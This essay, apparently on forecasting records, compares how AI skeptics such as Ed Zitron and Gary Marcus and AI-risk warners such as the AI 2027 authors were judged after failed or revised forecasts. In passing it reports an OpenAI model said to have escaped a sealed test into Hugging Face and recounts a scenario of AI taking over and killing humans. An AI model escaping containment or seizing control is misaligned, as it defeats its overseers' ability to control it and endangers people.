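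Most of Marcus's points about the proof are fair, though he repeated Alpöge's claim that it was 250,000 pages long, which Alpöge admitted the next day was a joke. Landymore puts the real figure at about 60,000. The main disagreement is over how far the method will spread. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent warner about AI, who expects it to work for "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. Marcus doubts that it will do much for biology, business or robotics. Both could be right, but then Marcus's view is less reassuring than it sounds, because software and cyberattacks are easy to test.

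The Deep Blue comparison doesn't settle anything either. Scientific American reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had already called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", meaning that the field had reached a turning point.

De Toffoli and Duede argue instead that a proof has to be intelligible to people and give them insight, and that the AI proofs so far fall short of this. This is a reasonable complaint about what mathematicians have gained, but it doesn't make the earlier forecasts correct. The people who doubted that AI would solve these problems weren't predicting that its solutions would be unreadable.

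### Forecasters who weren't skeptics

People with no reputation for doubting AI made the same mistake less explicitly. In the December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem of Millennium Prize standard was about 2054. That median doesn't rule out an earlier solution, and we can't tell from it what chance the researchers gave to 2026. If the chance was the same every year, a median of 2054 implies about 4% by autumn 2026. The penalty for that forecast would be a little over 3 on the logarithmic score, nearly as bad as the superforecasters' penalty on the Olympiad.

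Forecasts made closer to the event were often too low as well. Todd joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected. AI passed that score a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd says the early forecasts were too low because forecasters expected a recent speed-up to fade and didn't realize that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

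Even in the summer of 2026, people who followed mathematics closely were underestimating AI. In August, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". The same month, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. This was a report on the present, not a forecast, but the proof arrived three months later. According to Yudkowsky, one week before the announcement forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. A Quanta writer admitted that they had expected AI's effect on mathematics to be limited when they began an article in autumn 2025, and that they were surprised.

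These misses should reduce the penalty for skeptics. Nearly everyone, including good forecasters, underestimated AI in mathematics, so by the Bayesian benchmark underestimating it is weak evidence of poor judgment. Calling the opposite view a fantasy is stronger evidence, because most of the good forecasters who were wrong had allowed that they might be.

### What the skeptics got right

Skeptics were right that confident errors would persist. In February 2025 Marcus reported that xAI's Grok 3 had described a significant earthquake in Billings, Montana, that never happened. Models still make similar mistakes. In 2026, when Luu asked ChatGPT and Claude to check the review of Zitron, ChatGPT flagged a number of correct statements as errors, and Claude missed several real errors that ChatGPT found. But Luu says such checks had been nearly useless a year earlier and were now "halfway decent",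 so the problem is shrinking.

They were also right to distrust announcements. In October 2025 OpenAI said that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of those problems, checked the claim and refuted it within days. ZURB's *AI Astra proved a 1999 math problem in Lean* contrasts this with OpenAI's results of August 2026, which came with Lean proofs that anyone could check. Marcus adjusted at least partly to the better evidence. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* (2026), he called the Erdős result of May 2026 "clearly impressive" before urging people to read the fine print.

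Some of the industry's timelines failed outright. Musk had projected AI smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. In *‘It’s almost tragic’*, Lichtenberg (2025) reports Marcus's complaint that OpenAI had in effect sold GPT-5 as AGI, "and it just isn't". But Todd found that AI company leaders were usually only a little too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Skeptics were right that the executives were too optimistic, but mostly overestimated by how much.

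AI agents didn't transform work in 2025. By the end of that year, people were using AI for about 5.7% of work tasks, though this was more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. Lichtenberg also cites an MIT survey in which 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing.

The skeptics' best remaining point is that, as of October 2026, Todd found no large effects of AI on GDP or employment. Most forecasters, including Todd, had expected this too, so skeptics deserve little extra credit for it. But it does count against anyone who said mass unemployment would have arrived by now.

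## What failed reassurances have cost the people who made them

The best-known AI skeptics have kept their audiences after forecasts that failed badly. Ed Zitron's newsletter has more than doubled its subscribers since the end of 2024, and journalists still quote Gary Marcus as an expert. But subscriptions and quotations measure attention, and people can keep reading a commentator whose forecasts they no longer believe. The skeptics have lost credibility most clearly with writers who use AI themselves.

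### Zitron's readership

Zitron's case is the easiest to follow because he publishes subscriber numbers. He gave two in a post at the end of 2024 (Zitron, in *Thank You*) and a later one on a page that invites advertisers (Zitron, in *About Where's Your Ed At*). Wired profiled him in October 2025, between the post and the page, and Tsai (2026) quotes the profile in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions*.

| Date | Subscribers | Average monthly gain since the previous count |
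|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 22,000 | |
| End of 2024 | 49,250 | About 2,300 |
| October 2025 | Over 80,000 | About 3,000 |
| November 2026 | 105,000 | About 2,000 |

Several of his forecasts failed between the last two counts. Google's Gemini passed the user target he had called unrealistic. He had expected Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, to be sold in a fire sale and thought a price of even $10 billion implausible, but it sold for $60 billion. He had also said that the AI bubble would pop "no later than Q2 2026", but it didn't.

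Growth was about a third slower over that year, which could be a penalty. But GPT-5's disappointing launch, in the months before October 2025, probably sent him an unusual number of new readers. The figures are also too round to support a firm conclusion. His existing readers don't seem to have lost interest. He reported that 55% to 59% of them read each issue in 2024, and he now gives an open rate of 55% to 60%.

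A subscriber total can also rise while many people leave. If a fifth of the 80,000 had canceled over the year, Zitron would have needed 41,000 new subscribers to reach 105,000. None of these counts separates paying subscribers from free ones, although a paying reader's cancellation is much better evidence of a penalty than a free reader's. His podcast, *Better Offline*, is even harder to judge. Wired reported that it had reached Spotify's top 20 technology shows, but the show's owner, iHeartRadio, wouldn't give the Financial Times his listener numbers, according to an extract in Talking Biz News.

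His book contract is weak evidence either way. Penguin Random House bought *Why Everything Stopped Working* in the second half of 2024, before most of these forecasts could fail. The publication date has since slipped from 2026 to mid-2027, but books run late for many reasons.

Zitron also runs a public relations firm whose clients are mostly technology companies, including some in AI, according to Longreads (2025). When Wired asked whether his attacks on the AI industry had cost the firm any business, he said no. We have only his word for this, and clients presumably hire him for publicity rather than forecasts.

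Zitron has also kept receiving invitations. In November 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, hosted him on its podcast and called his work on AI finances "must-reads, even for his critics" (Bateman and Zitron, 2025, *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*). By September 2026 he had also given Vanity Fair an interview, which Heer considered soft (2026, *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*). The magazine asked him one question about his wrong predictions, and he replied that he had learned a lot in two years. He also said language models were probably a $30 billion-a-year industry once you removed the "insane financialization", although OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached annualized revenue of $100 billion in July.

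Heer thinks Zitron benefits from writing so much, because people remember something milder than what he wrote. If so, many of the journalists who call him don't know about his errors, rather than having forgiven them.

### How followers defend a failed forecast

Some of Zitron's followers do hear about the errors and defend him anyway. Luu read every major discussion of him on two forums popular with programmers, and some elsewhere, and kept finding the same few replies.

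One reply from Zitron's defenders was that the critic had refuted some points but hadn't dealt with some other argument. A more common reply was that people attack Zitron's style and never address his points. Luu compared the comment times and found that other people had generally already described specific errors in the same discussion. Many defenders denied that Zitron had made the claim in question. For example, they denied he had said that language models couldn't improve further for fundamental reasons, though he had said so repeatedly in 2024 and 2025. Others changed the subject to AI promoters who had also been wrong.

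Another reply was that Zitron isn't wrong, "just early". That is a reasonable defense of a forecast with no deadline, but a much weaker one when the deadline is June 2026. It makes no sense for his January 2026 claim that models were basically the same as a year before, because that claim was about the past. Some followers do believe that claim, and a fair share of the people who wrote to Luu to object to the review said that models hadn't improved since 2023 or 2024. A few objected that Luu works for Nvidia, which isn't true.

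The reply about unanswered arguments has the most merit, because Zitron has written so much that a hostile critic could always find something foolish. But by the Bayesian benchmark, one failed claim made with near certainty is strong evidence of poor judgment, even if many of his other points are sound. AI promoters' errors are a reason to trust them less, but they don't restore trust in Zitron.

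Zitron has defended his forecast more effectively by disputing the outcome. When OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month in 2026, he said he would bet that the company was counting free usage as sales, but admitted that he had no proof. A reader who trusts Zitron more than OpenAI may then take a figure that should count against his forecast as evidence that OpenAI lies. The simulated groups described earlier split into lasting camps in much the same way.

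Luu's account shows how Zitron's followers defend him, but not how many use each defense. It gives no counts, and readers who quietly lost faith in Zitron are unlikely to defend him in a forum. His own subreddit would be an even worse sample. Commenters elsewhere reported bans there for posting anything that indicated AI had improved, though Luu didn't test this.

### Marcus and the press

Press coverage shows Marcus's standing more clearly than subscriber counts do, and the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 improved that standing a lot. Within weeks, Lichtenberg wrote in Fortune that Marcus's words carried "a particularly distinctive weight", under a headline about the backlash against AI "validating" him. Marcus cited his 2022 essay about deep learning hitting a wall, and described himself as a realist who had correctly foreseen the problems. Marcus later recalled that at about the same time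 he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the bestseller on extinction by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for the Times Literary Supplement.

Marcus got a lot of credit on the basis of one product launch. OpenAI had oversold GPT-5, so the disappointment was weak evidence that progress was stopping. An AI system had reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad the month before. Marcus himself told Lichtenberg that the model wasn't bad, just not the leap people had been led to expect. Journalists seem to have judged his claims against OpenAI's sales talk, and by that standard he did well.

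Marcus's press standing has not obviously dropped since the mathematics results of 2026, even though he had dismissed Eric Schmidt's forecast of such progress as "pure fantasy". In October, a month after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, a news headline still described him as an "AI expert". Talking Points Memo had introduced him as "highly respected" earlier in the dispute.

Both articles, though, were about the dangers of AI rather than whether it would keep improving. Journalists may have imposed a fair and limited penalty by no longer asking him about what he got wrong. More likely they were following the news, which by autumn 2026 was largely about danger, and never looked up the Schmidt remark. Reporters go to the industry's best-known critic when a product disappoints, but they have little reason after a breakthrough to search for people who said it wouldn't happen.

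The Riemann proof may be different because it got so much attention and Marcus responded to it at length. But Alpöge announced it only on November 20, 2026, so it's too early to tell.

### Where a penalty landed

The clearest case of a skeptic losing credibility is Ed Zitron. In 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper also thought AI might be a bubble, since models like GPT-4 were impressive mostly for what they suggested about the future. In *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, published in The Argument in April 2026, Piper reviewed two years of Zitron's work and concluded that nothing he said was useful to anyone who thinks the AI companies are probably not frauds.

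Piper objected less to Zitron's failed forecasts than to his not admitting how much his argument had changed. The essay links to six times he said the bubble was about to burst. His conclusion stayed the same, but his reasons changed. In 2024 and 2025 he argued that businesses weren't really using AI and that it "cannot do much more than it is currently doing". By 2026 businesses were using it and it could do much more, so he shifted toward arguing that the companies were lying about their revenue.

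It seems fair to penalize people for keeping a conclusion after losing the reasons for it. Most good forecasters underestimated AI too, but they are much less likely to do this.

Most of Zitron's other critics hadn't trusted him to begin with. Luu had never read him before starting the review, so the harsh verdict was a first impression rather than a loss of trust. Heer complained that the press keeps casting Zitron as the AI skeptic when "more qualified, sober, and accurate options" exist. Juho Snellman, whom Luu quotes, is a partial exception. Snellman used to think Zitron was just incompetent at economics, but now thinks he is deceiving people on purpose, because his errors all favor the same side.

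People who use AI in their own work seem to have been the harshest judges. Piper pays $100 a month for Claude and uses it for tasks such as reproducing academic papers, and Luu uses AI agents for programming, so both could check the claim that models had stopped improving against their own experience. A friend of Luu's stopped listening to one interview after Zitron disputed the interviewer's view that models had improved over the past year. But when Luu looked at the video's top comments, they all supported Zitron, and some accused the interviewer of bias.

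The size of the penalty probably depends a lot on whether the audience can test the claim. Programmers and mathematicians are likely to penalize failed claims about AI's abilities relatively heavily, while people who rarely use AI, or who dislike it too much to try it, are likely to penalize them only lightly.

### Skeptics who changed their minds

The few recent examples suggest that skeptics who publicly change their minds can gain credibility, at least with some audiences. They could also lose it, both for the error and for deserting their side.

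David Robinson led the team that wrote OpenAI's public safety documentation. He joined in 2023, skeptical of both AI triumphalism and predictions of doom. After three years, he was no longer sure that the arguments about catastrophic risk were wrong, and in autumn 2026 he announced his resignation in The Atlantic. The New York Times then published Ezra Klein's interview with him.

Josh Marshall discussed that interview in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* on October 8. He had been writing skeptically about AI doom and was looking for someone who had seen the work from inside but didn't come from Silicon Valley, and Robinson seemed to qualify. Marshall found Robinson's call to regulate advanced AI somewhat like nuclear power or aviation "eminently reasonable", but suspected that anyone who works at a company for three years absorbs some of its assumptions.

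Robinson's credibility came largely from his earlier skepticism, since it's hard to suspect a former skeptic of predicting doom whatever the evidence. But Marshall describes that skepticism as a general outlook. If Robinson never published a forecast that failed, he had no error to be penalized for.

The writer Dylan Matthews used to dismiss people who made dramatic forecasts about AI, and later acknowledged that he had been wrong. A summary of his essay *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot* lists what misled him, including too much trust that mainstream institutions would notice transformative changes and a bias against arguments that require several leaps of imagination. He was impressed by the forecasts for 2025 that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024, which erred mostly by underestimating AI revenue. He also credited Leopold Aschenbrenner, who projected in 2024 that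 spending on AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, when it was on course for $650 billion to $700 billion.

Matthews therefore trusted a whole class of sources less, much as people in the doctor experiment lost some trust in all doctors after one made a mistake. Academics who had given careful reasons for doubt may have lost credibility with him along with those who had merely scoffed.

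Some editors apparently expect an admission of error to attract readers. In November 2026, Defense One ran a report that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year under a headline that began "I was seriously wrong" (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*).

These examples probably make recanting look safer than it is. Skeptics who expected a bad reception may have kept quiet, and Robinson and Matthews both moved toward a view that was gaining ground. Zitron would have much more to lose if he said that AI companies were sound businesses, because hostility to them is a large part of what he sells.

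### What readers come for

Zitron's audience grew through a series of failed reassurances, and Marcus's dismissal of Schmidt hasn't visibly hurt him. This may mean that popular skeptics aren't penalized for false reassurance, but there are two other explanations for why their audiences stayed.

The skeptics' broader case may have held up even though particular forecasts failed. One reader whom Tsai quotes thinks Zitron is right that OpenAI and Anthropic probably can't earn enough to meet their commitments, that managers push AI on their staff without understanding it, and that building too many data centers could cause an economic crisis. Piper describes an analysis by the research group Epoch AI that gives this view some support. It found that OpenAI made money from running GPT-5, but not enough to recover the cost of developing it before a newer model replaced it. A company in that position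 could go bankrupt even if its products are excellent.

This is a good reason to keep listening to financial critics of AI, but a weaker reason to listen to Zitron in particular. He can't easily use the Epoch analysis because he rejects the figures it relies on. In Newcomer's *Ed Zitron Unfiltered on OpenAI, Anthropic*, he said that the biggest part of the con is financial and that he had never disputed that language models can do some coding. That may be how he sees his case now, but in 2024 his financial argument depended on the models not getting much better, and they did.

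The second explanation is that readers come for criticism of the industry, not forecasts. Zitron advertises his paid newsletter as offering long analyses of the finances of Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI (Zitron, 2026, *The AI Hater's Manifesto*). He wrote in *Thank You* that whenever he worried he had gone too far, he heard from people who felt the same "frustration and outrage". A reader who wants criticism has little reason to cancel because Gemini gained more users than expected. The Wired profile, in an extract on Longreads, said he also holds out "the seductive promise of some great comeuppance". That is a forecast, but it can't be proved wrong as long as it has no date.

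This probably explains most of his success. But Luu found that people cite Zitron as somebody who has looked at the numbers, so they do rely on him for facts, and some of those facts have been badly wrong. His estimate of Anthropic's 2025 revenue seemed to suggest a problem with the company's figures. The journalist Timothy B. Lee checked the spreadsheet behind it and found that it left out ten days of February, counted ten days of March twice and treated two autumn months as one. Correcting these errors removed the discrepancy. If readers were paying mainly for accurate financial analysis, a mistake like that should have hurt him more than a failed forecast about AI models, and there's no sign that it did.

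Zitron's record is also an imperfect test of how audiences treat false reassurance, because he was sounding an alarm at the same time. He told readers that AI wouldn't get much better, but in *Thank You* he also predicted that its failure would damage the stock market, eliminate tens of thousands of jobs and cause a depression in the technology industry. Readers may have forgiven the reassurance because they were still worried about the harm he predicted.

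## What failed alarms have cost, and how the two penalties compare

The best-known people who warn about AI, like the skeptics, have mostly kept their platforms after forecasts that seemed to fail. Critics seem to punish alarms sooner, sometimes before the deadline has passed, and they often blame warners for other people's mistakes. But there is no good evidence that a failed alarm reduces trust in its author more than an equally confident failed reassurance does, and nobody appears to have tested this in an experiment.

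### AI 2027 and its dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) drew more mockery than any other alarm. It describes AI taking over its own development and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI systems kill all humans by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centers, as recounted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, already had a reputation as a forecaster. He had written a similar story in 2021 about the years to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* called a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of what followed.

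AI 2027 has a more confident title than its authors' forecasts justified. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but a forecaster can think that and still expect the event later, because the chances for all the later years add up. Announcing the scenario on Astral Codex Ten, one co-author suggested treating it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which means roughly a one in five chance of things moving that quickly. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, a 20% forecast will receive a penalty of 0.22 under the logarithmic score. Even a 45% forecast would receive a penalty of only 0.60.

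AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving.

| When they said it | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

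The mockery began in November 2025, when Kokotajlo posted that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry and felt misled. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* included the revision and quoted an OpenAI employee's response, "bro what." In January 2026, after Kokotajlo and his co-authors released a new forecasting model, the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described them as "backpedaling".

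Some of this was unfair. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, complained that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied the authors were confident about 2027. Several outlets had also exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with a different kind of figure from the new model. The Irish Examiner gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, which looked like a delay of about seven years from 2027, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by less than three. The authors had chosen the scenario's title, though, and they admitted that they hadn't displayed their old medians very prominently.

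Strangely, this penalty came before anything had failed. The year 2027 was still more than a year away, and the authors had revised their forecast in response to new evidence, as good forecasters do.

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding forward again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared how fast each measurable quantity was moving with its pace in the scenario, and put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised that estimate to between 70% and 90%. At a 75% pace, a development due after 12 months in the scenario would arrive after 16.

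The authors assigned these grades themselves, and the results depend on which measures they included and how they combined them. The August update reported some misses. China had apparently not merged its AI projects as the scenario predicted, and public concern about AI had not grown as much as predicted, at least in the survey chosen. Todd offers a partial outside check. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, and Todd ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts he compared.

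METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI itself. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect AI that can replace human AI researchers in 2027. Three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. That forecast incurs a penalty of at least 3.2 on the logarithmic score, not far below the superforecasters' penalty for the Olympiad. The people the press had mocked as alarmists had underestimated the acceleration, and it was one of their worst-scoring misses.

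METR is uncertain about its estimate and wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, and the scenario could still fail. The grading also concerns only capability, and Anthropic's revenue is almost no evidence about whether a superintelligent AI would kill anyone.

The authors don't seem to have lost much access because of the mockery. They gave their sequel, which proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, to Axios first. Axios reported on it in July 2026 and noted that Vice President JD Vance had read the original (Axios, *First look*, 2026). On September 30 Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee, according to the AI Futures Project. The clearest sign of lost trust is the anger of Krishnan, whose opinion matters for policy.

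### Refuted too soon

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had posted even earlier, on August 9, 2025, that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. GPT-5 had launched days before. His post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints, said that warners had expected one model to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become godlike. Instead, he wrote, five American companies had models of similar ability and kept overtaking one another.

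This was a fair point against the idea that one company would pull far ahead of its rivals. It was weak evidence against fast takeoff, because the takeoff in *AI 2027* was two years away and depended on AI doing most AI research. People who expected that takeoff could also have expected rival companies to be close together in 2025. Suppose they would have given this a 70% chance, and everyone else 90%. A listener who thought the warners were 50% likely to be right should then have lowered that to 44%, which is too small a change to justify calling them "wrong".

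*GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, published in Transformer, noted at the time that GPT-5 was exactly on METR's long-run trend and warned that people like Sacks would get a false sense of security. METR's 2026 estimate makes that warning look justified. But Sacks did write that the situation "could change", so under strict scoring his statement doesn't clearly count as false reassurance, and his claim about competition between companies may still hold.

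Sacks got a much gentler reception than Kokotajlo did. Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, endorsed him and added that GPT-5 was evidence against both the destructive and the utopian extremes. Fortune (2025) placed him between Jensen Huang and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Both treated his reassurance as a moderate view, and a forecast of doom can't pass for one.

### Two centuries of lost jobs

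Sacks also called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself". Such warnings are easy to dismiss because people have made them since the Luddites. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* traces them through a 1930 essay by John Maynard Keynes and treats the fear as one that history has repeatedly disproved. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Don't Panic* (2026) makes the same case about AI, though it expects some workers to lose their jobs, as in earlier waves of technology.

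This history is a good reason to start with a low probability of mass unemployment, but it gives little reason to distrust a particular person who warns of it now, because other people made the earlier mistakes, about other machines. Those mistakes do count against someone who repeats the old argument that machines destroy more work than they create. But the argument that AI will eventually do every task more cheaply than a person is a different one, which past machines didn't test.

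Hinton's forecast about radiologists has already failed, but a more serious test of such warnings is close. AI 2027's November update gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. If it does and offices still employ people, that would repeat Hinton's error about radiologists on a much larger scale.

### September 2026

The extinction warnings of September 2026 show how easily people who warn about AI can regain attention. In March, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) had noted that the public had moved on since the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Then Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee who had just left Anthropic, posted that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed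 and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Hubinger's post already had 37.2 million views when Marcus reproduced it a day later. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees were more concerned, according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*.

Coxon was mainly reporting what his colleagues thought. That part of his claim could be checked immediately, and Hubinger and Marks supported it. His report can't turn out to be a false alarm even if everyone is still alive in 2030, although the belief he reported can.

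CNN and Fox both interviewed Coxon, and NBC News, TIME and Variety also covered him, according to a hostile article in The Daily Wire. The headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning had spread when so many others hadn't. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) suggested that people outside the labs were hearing it as a safety alarm, as if Boeing's head of safety had announced a one in ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence. Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society whom Ball quotes, gave the simpler explanation that such claims always get huge coverage, but the quiet spring suggests that they don't.

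Some critics objected to the warnings themselves rather than to the warners' record. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, faulted Coxon for not saying what anyone should do about the danger. Ball accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but thought Hubinger's number had no basis. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to an OpenAI model that had escaped a sealed test and got into the data platform Hugging Face. Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether that was all the evidence Coxon had.

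In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) lists a century of false alarms, including the scholar Hans Morgenthau's 1979 declaration that the world was moving "ineluctably" toward nuclear war. Mueller thinks Morgenthau's certainty damaged his credibility as the years passed, and that people who warn about AI have been more careful. He writes that if humanity survives the decade, they can claim to have been "90 percent right".

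He has identified a real asymmetry, but humanity's survival would be only weak evidence against those who warned of extinction. After ten years without extinction, someone who had given it a 10% chance would receive a penalty of 0.11 on the logarithmic score, and someone who had given it 1% would receive 0.01. A listener who had trusted them equally should then favor the second by only 52% to 48%, so the first would deserve little blame and the second little credit. Mueller's list also has a selection problem. Nobody could ever compile a list of correct predictions of human extinction, so a perfect record of failure is less informative here than it would be for predictions of recession.

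### Charged with other people's promises

In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Ioan Marc Jones (2026) makes the broadest version of the complaint. He cites Bill Gates's 2004 promise that spam would disappear within two years, Mark Zuckerberg's forecast that people would work and shop in the metaverse, Elon Musk's prediction of a man on Mars within ten years, and Sam Altman's claim that AI will fix the climate crisis. All four are overclaims rather than warnings, and neither Coxon nor Hubinger made any of them.

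Altman has both sold AI and called for caution about it, so critics can fairly hold his sales record against his warnings. Critics who extend the charge to a researcher who has just quit over safety have to assume that everyone in the industry is running the same campaign. Jones seems to assume this, since he describes the warnings as self-promotion disguised as self-criticism.

His list also includes actual warnings, about lost jobs and loss of control, and he writes that none have come true. The Hugging Face episode is at least a small counterexample. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball quotes, blames it on OpenAI's poor security and says the operators could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. But evidence of carelessness doesn't refute a warning that companies will fail to control their systems.

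Jones, writing for a campaign against AI, calls the threat from rogue systems "very real" and fears that exaggeration will stop people believing in it. He offers no evidence that this has happened. He says that 89% of the public supports regulation, which doesn't suggest that people have stopped listening to warnings.

Marcus makes a separate complaint that such warnings enrich the AI companies. He argued in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that the campaign's biggest single effect was to make those companies more powerful. If he is right, that's a good reason to wish the warners had kept quiet, but it isn't evidence that their forecasts were bad, because an accurate warning could have had the same effect.

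### Comparing like with like

Zitron's misses and Hubinger's 10% differ in so many ways that we learn little from comparing them. A fair comparison needs an alarm and a reassurance that were about equally confident, had similar deadlines and reached similar audiences. The record contains three rough matches.

| Alarm | Reassurance | What they share | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Marcus on deep learning's "wall" (2022) | Hedged text under a bold title; technology press | Mockery within nine months for *AI 2027*; praise for Marcus after GPT-5 |
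| Hinton on radiologists (2016) | Marcus calling Schmidt's mathematics forecast "pure fantasy" (2025) | High confidence; clear failure; general press | Critics still cite Hinton's error; Marcus's has had little visible effect |
| Zitron on the AI bubble popping by mid-2026 | Zitron on Google's "unrealistic" target for Gemini users | Same speaker and readers; near certainty | No obvious loss of readers from either |

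The alarm fared worse in the first two pairs, but each comparison has an obvious flaw. Marcus's essay gave no date, so journalists had no revision to report. Hinton's critics have had years to bring up his error, while Marcus's dismissal of Schmidt was proved wrong only in autumn 2026.

Zitron's pair is the best match because the speaker and audience are the same in both cases. It suggests that loyal readers forgive both errors. But his alarm concerned the finances of an industry that many of his readers dislike, so they may have been happy to hear it again. We can't assume that people would be as patient with a failed forecast of their own deaths.

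There is also no alarm that closely matches a near-certain reassurance that failed on a short deadline. The prominent extinction warnings either give a modest probability or have no near date. The closest equivalent is Mueller's example of Morgenthau, but Mueller doesn't measure how much credibility Morgenthau lost.

Alarms probably attract public ridicule sooner than reassurances do, but the evidence doesn't show that the people who raise them lose more invitations, readers or influence. Kokotajlo and Marcus both still had officials or journalists asking for their views after their worst publicity.

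### Why alarms might cost more

If the two penalties differ, people's prior beliefs could explain some of the difference. In the model of trust that von Sydow and colleagues studied, a listener who thinks a danger has a 0.1% chance will lower their trust in the source of a warning from 0.67 to about 0.50 on hearing it, before anything has happened. The Spectator Australia's columnist seems to have reacted this way in *No sacred cows*, rejecting warnings about AI partly because human-level AI seemed a long way off. But a listener who is almost sure of catastrophe would distrust a reassurance just as much. Prior beliefs therefore make the penalties differ only if most of the audience leans one way. They also don't explain the anger of Krishnan, who seems to have been angry because he had taken *AI 2027* seriously.

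Suspicion of the warners' motives fits the September reaction better. *AI alarmism is all too human* (Pitcher, 2026) claims that whenever AI drops out of the news, someone from the industry says it will kill us, because the attention helps investment. The subtitle of Ball's second article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed. Sacks instead accused warners of plotting against the AI companies. In November 2025 he blamed hostility to AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

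Under the Bayesian benchmark, listeners who think AI companies exaggerate danger should give less weight to a warning from Anthropic, and those who think the companies play it down should give it more. People who offer reassurance have motives too, since Huang sells chips and Sacks was defending a policy of winning the AI race. Suspicion therefore explains a gap between the two penalties only if people apply it more to those who warn.

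Group loyalty explains the nastiest reactions, but it doesn't explain most reactions. Marcus describes people "apparently on the right" spreading falsehoods about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and calling him a Democratic operative without real evidence. The Spectator Australia links people who warn about AI to climate campaigners, so that readers who reject one group can reject the other. But Fox gave Coxon airtime, and Ball, Jones and Marcus all want AI regulated. Pitcher was uncomfortable agreeing with Donald Trump.

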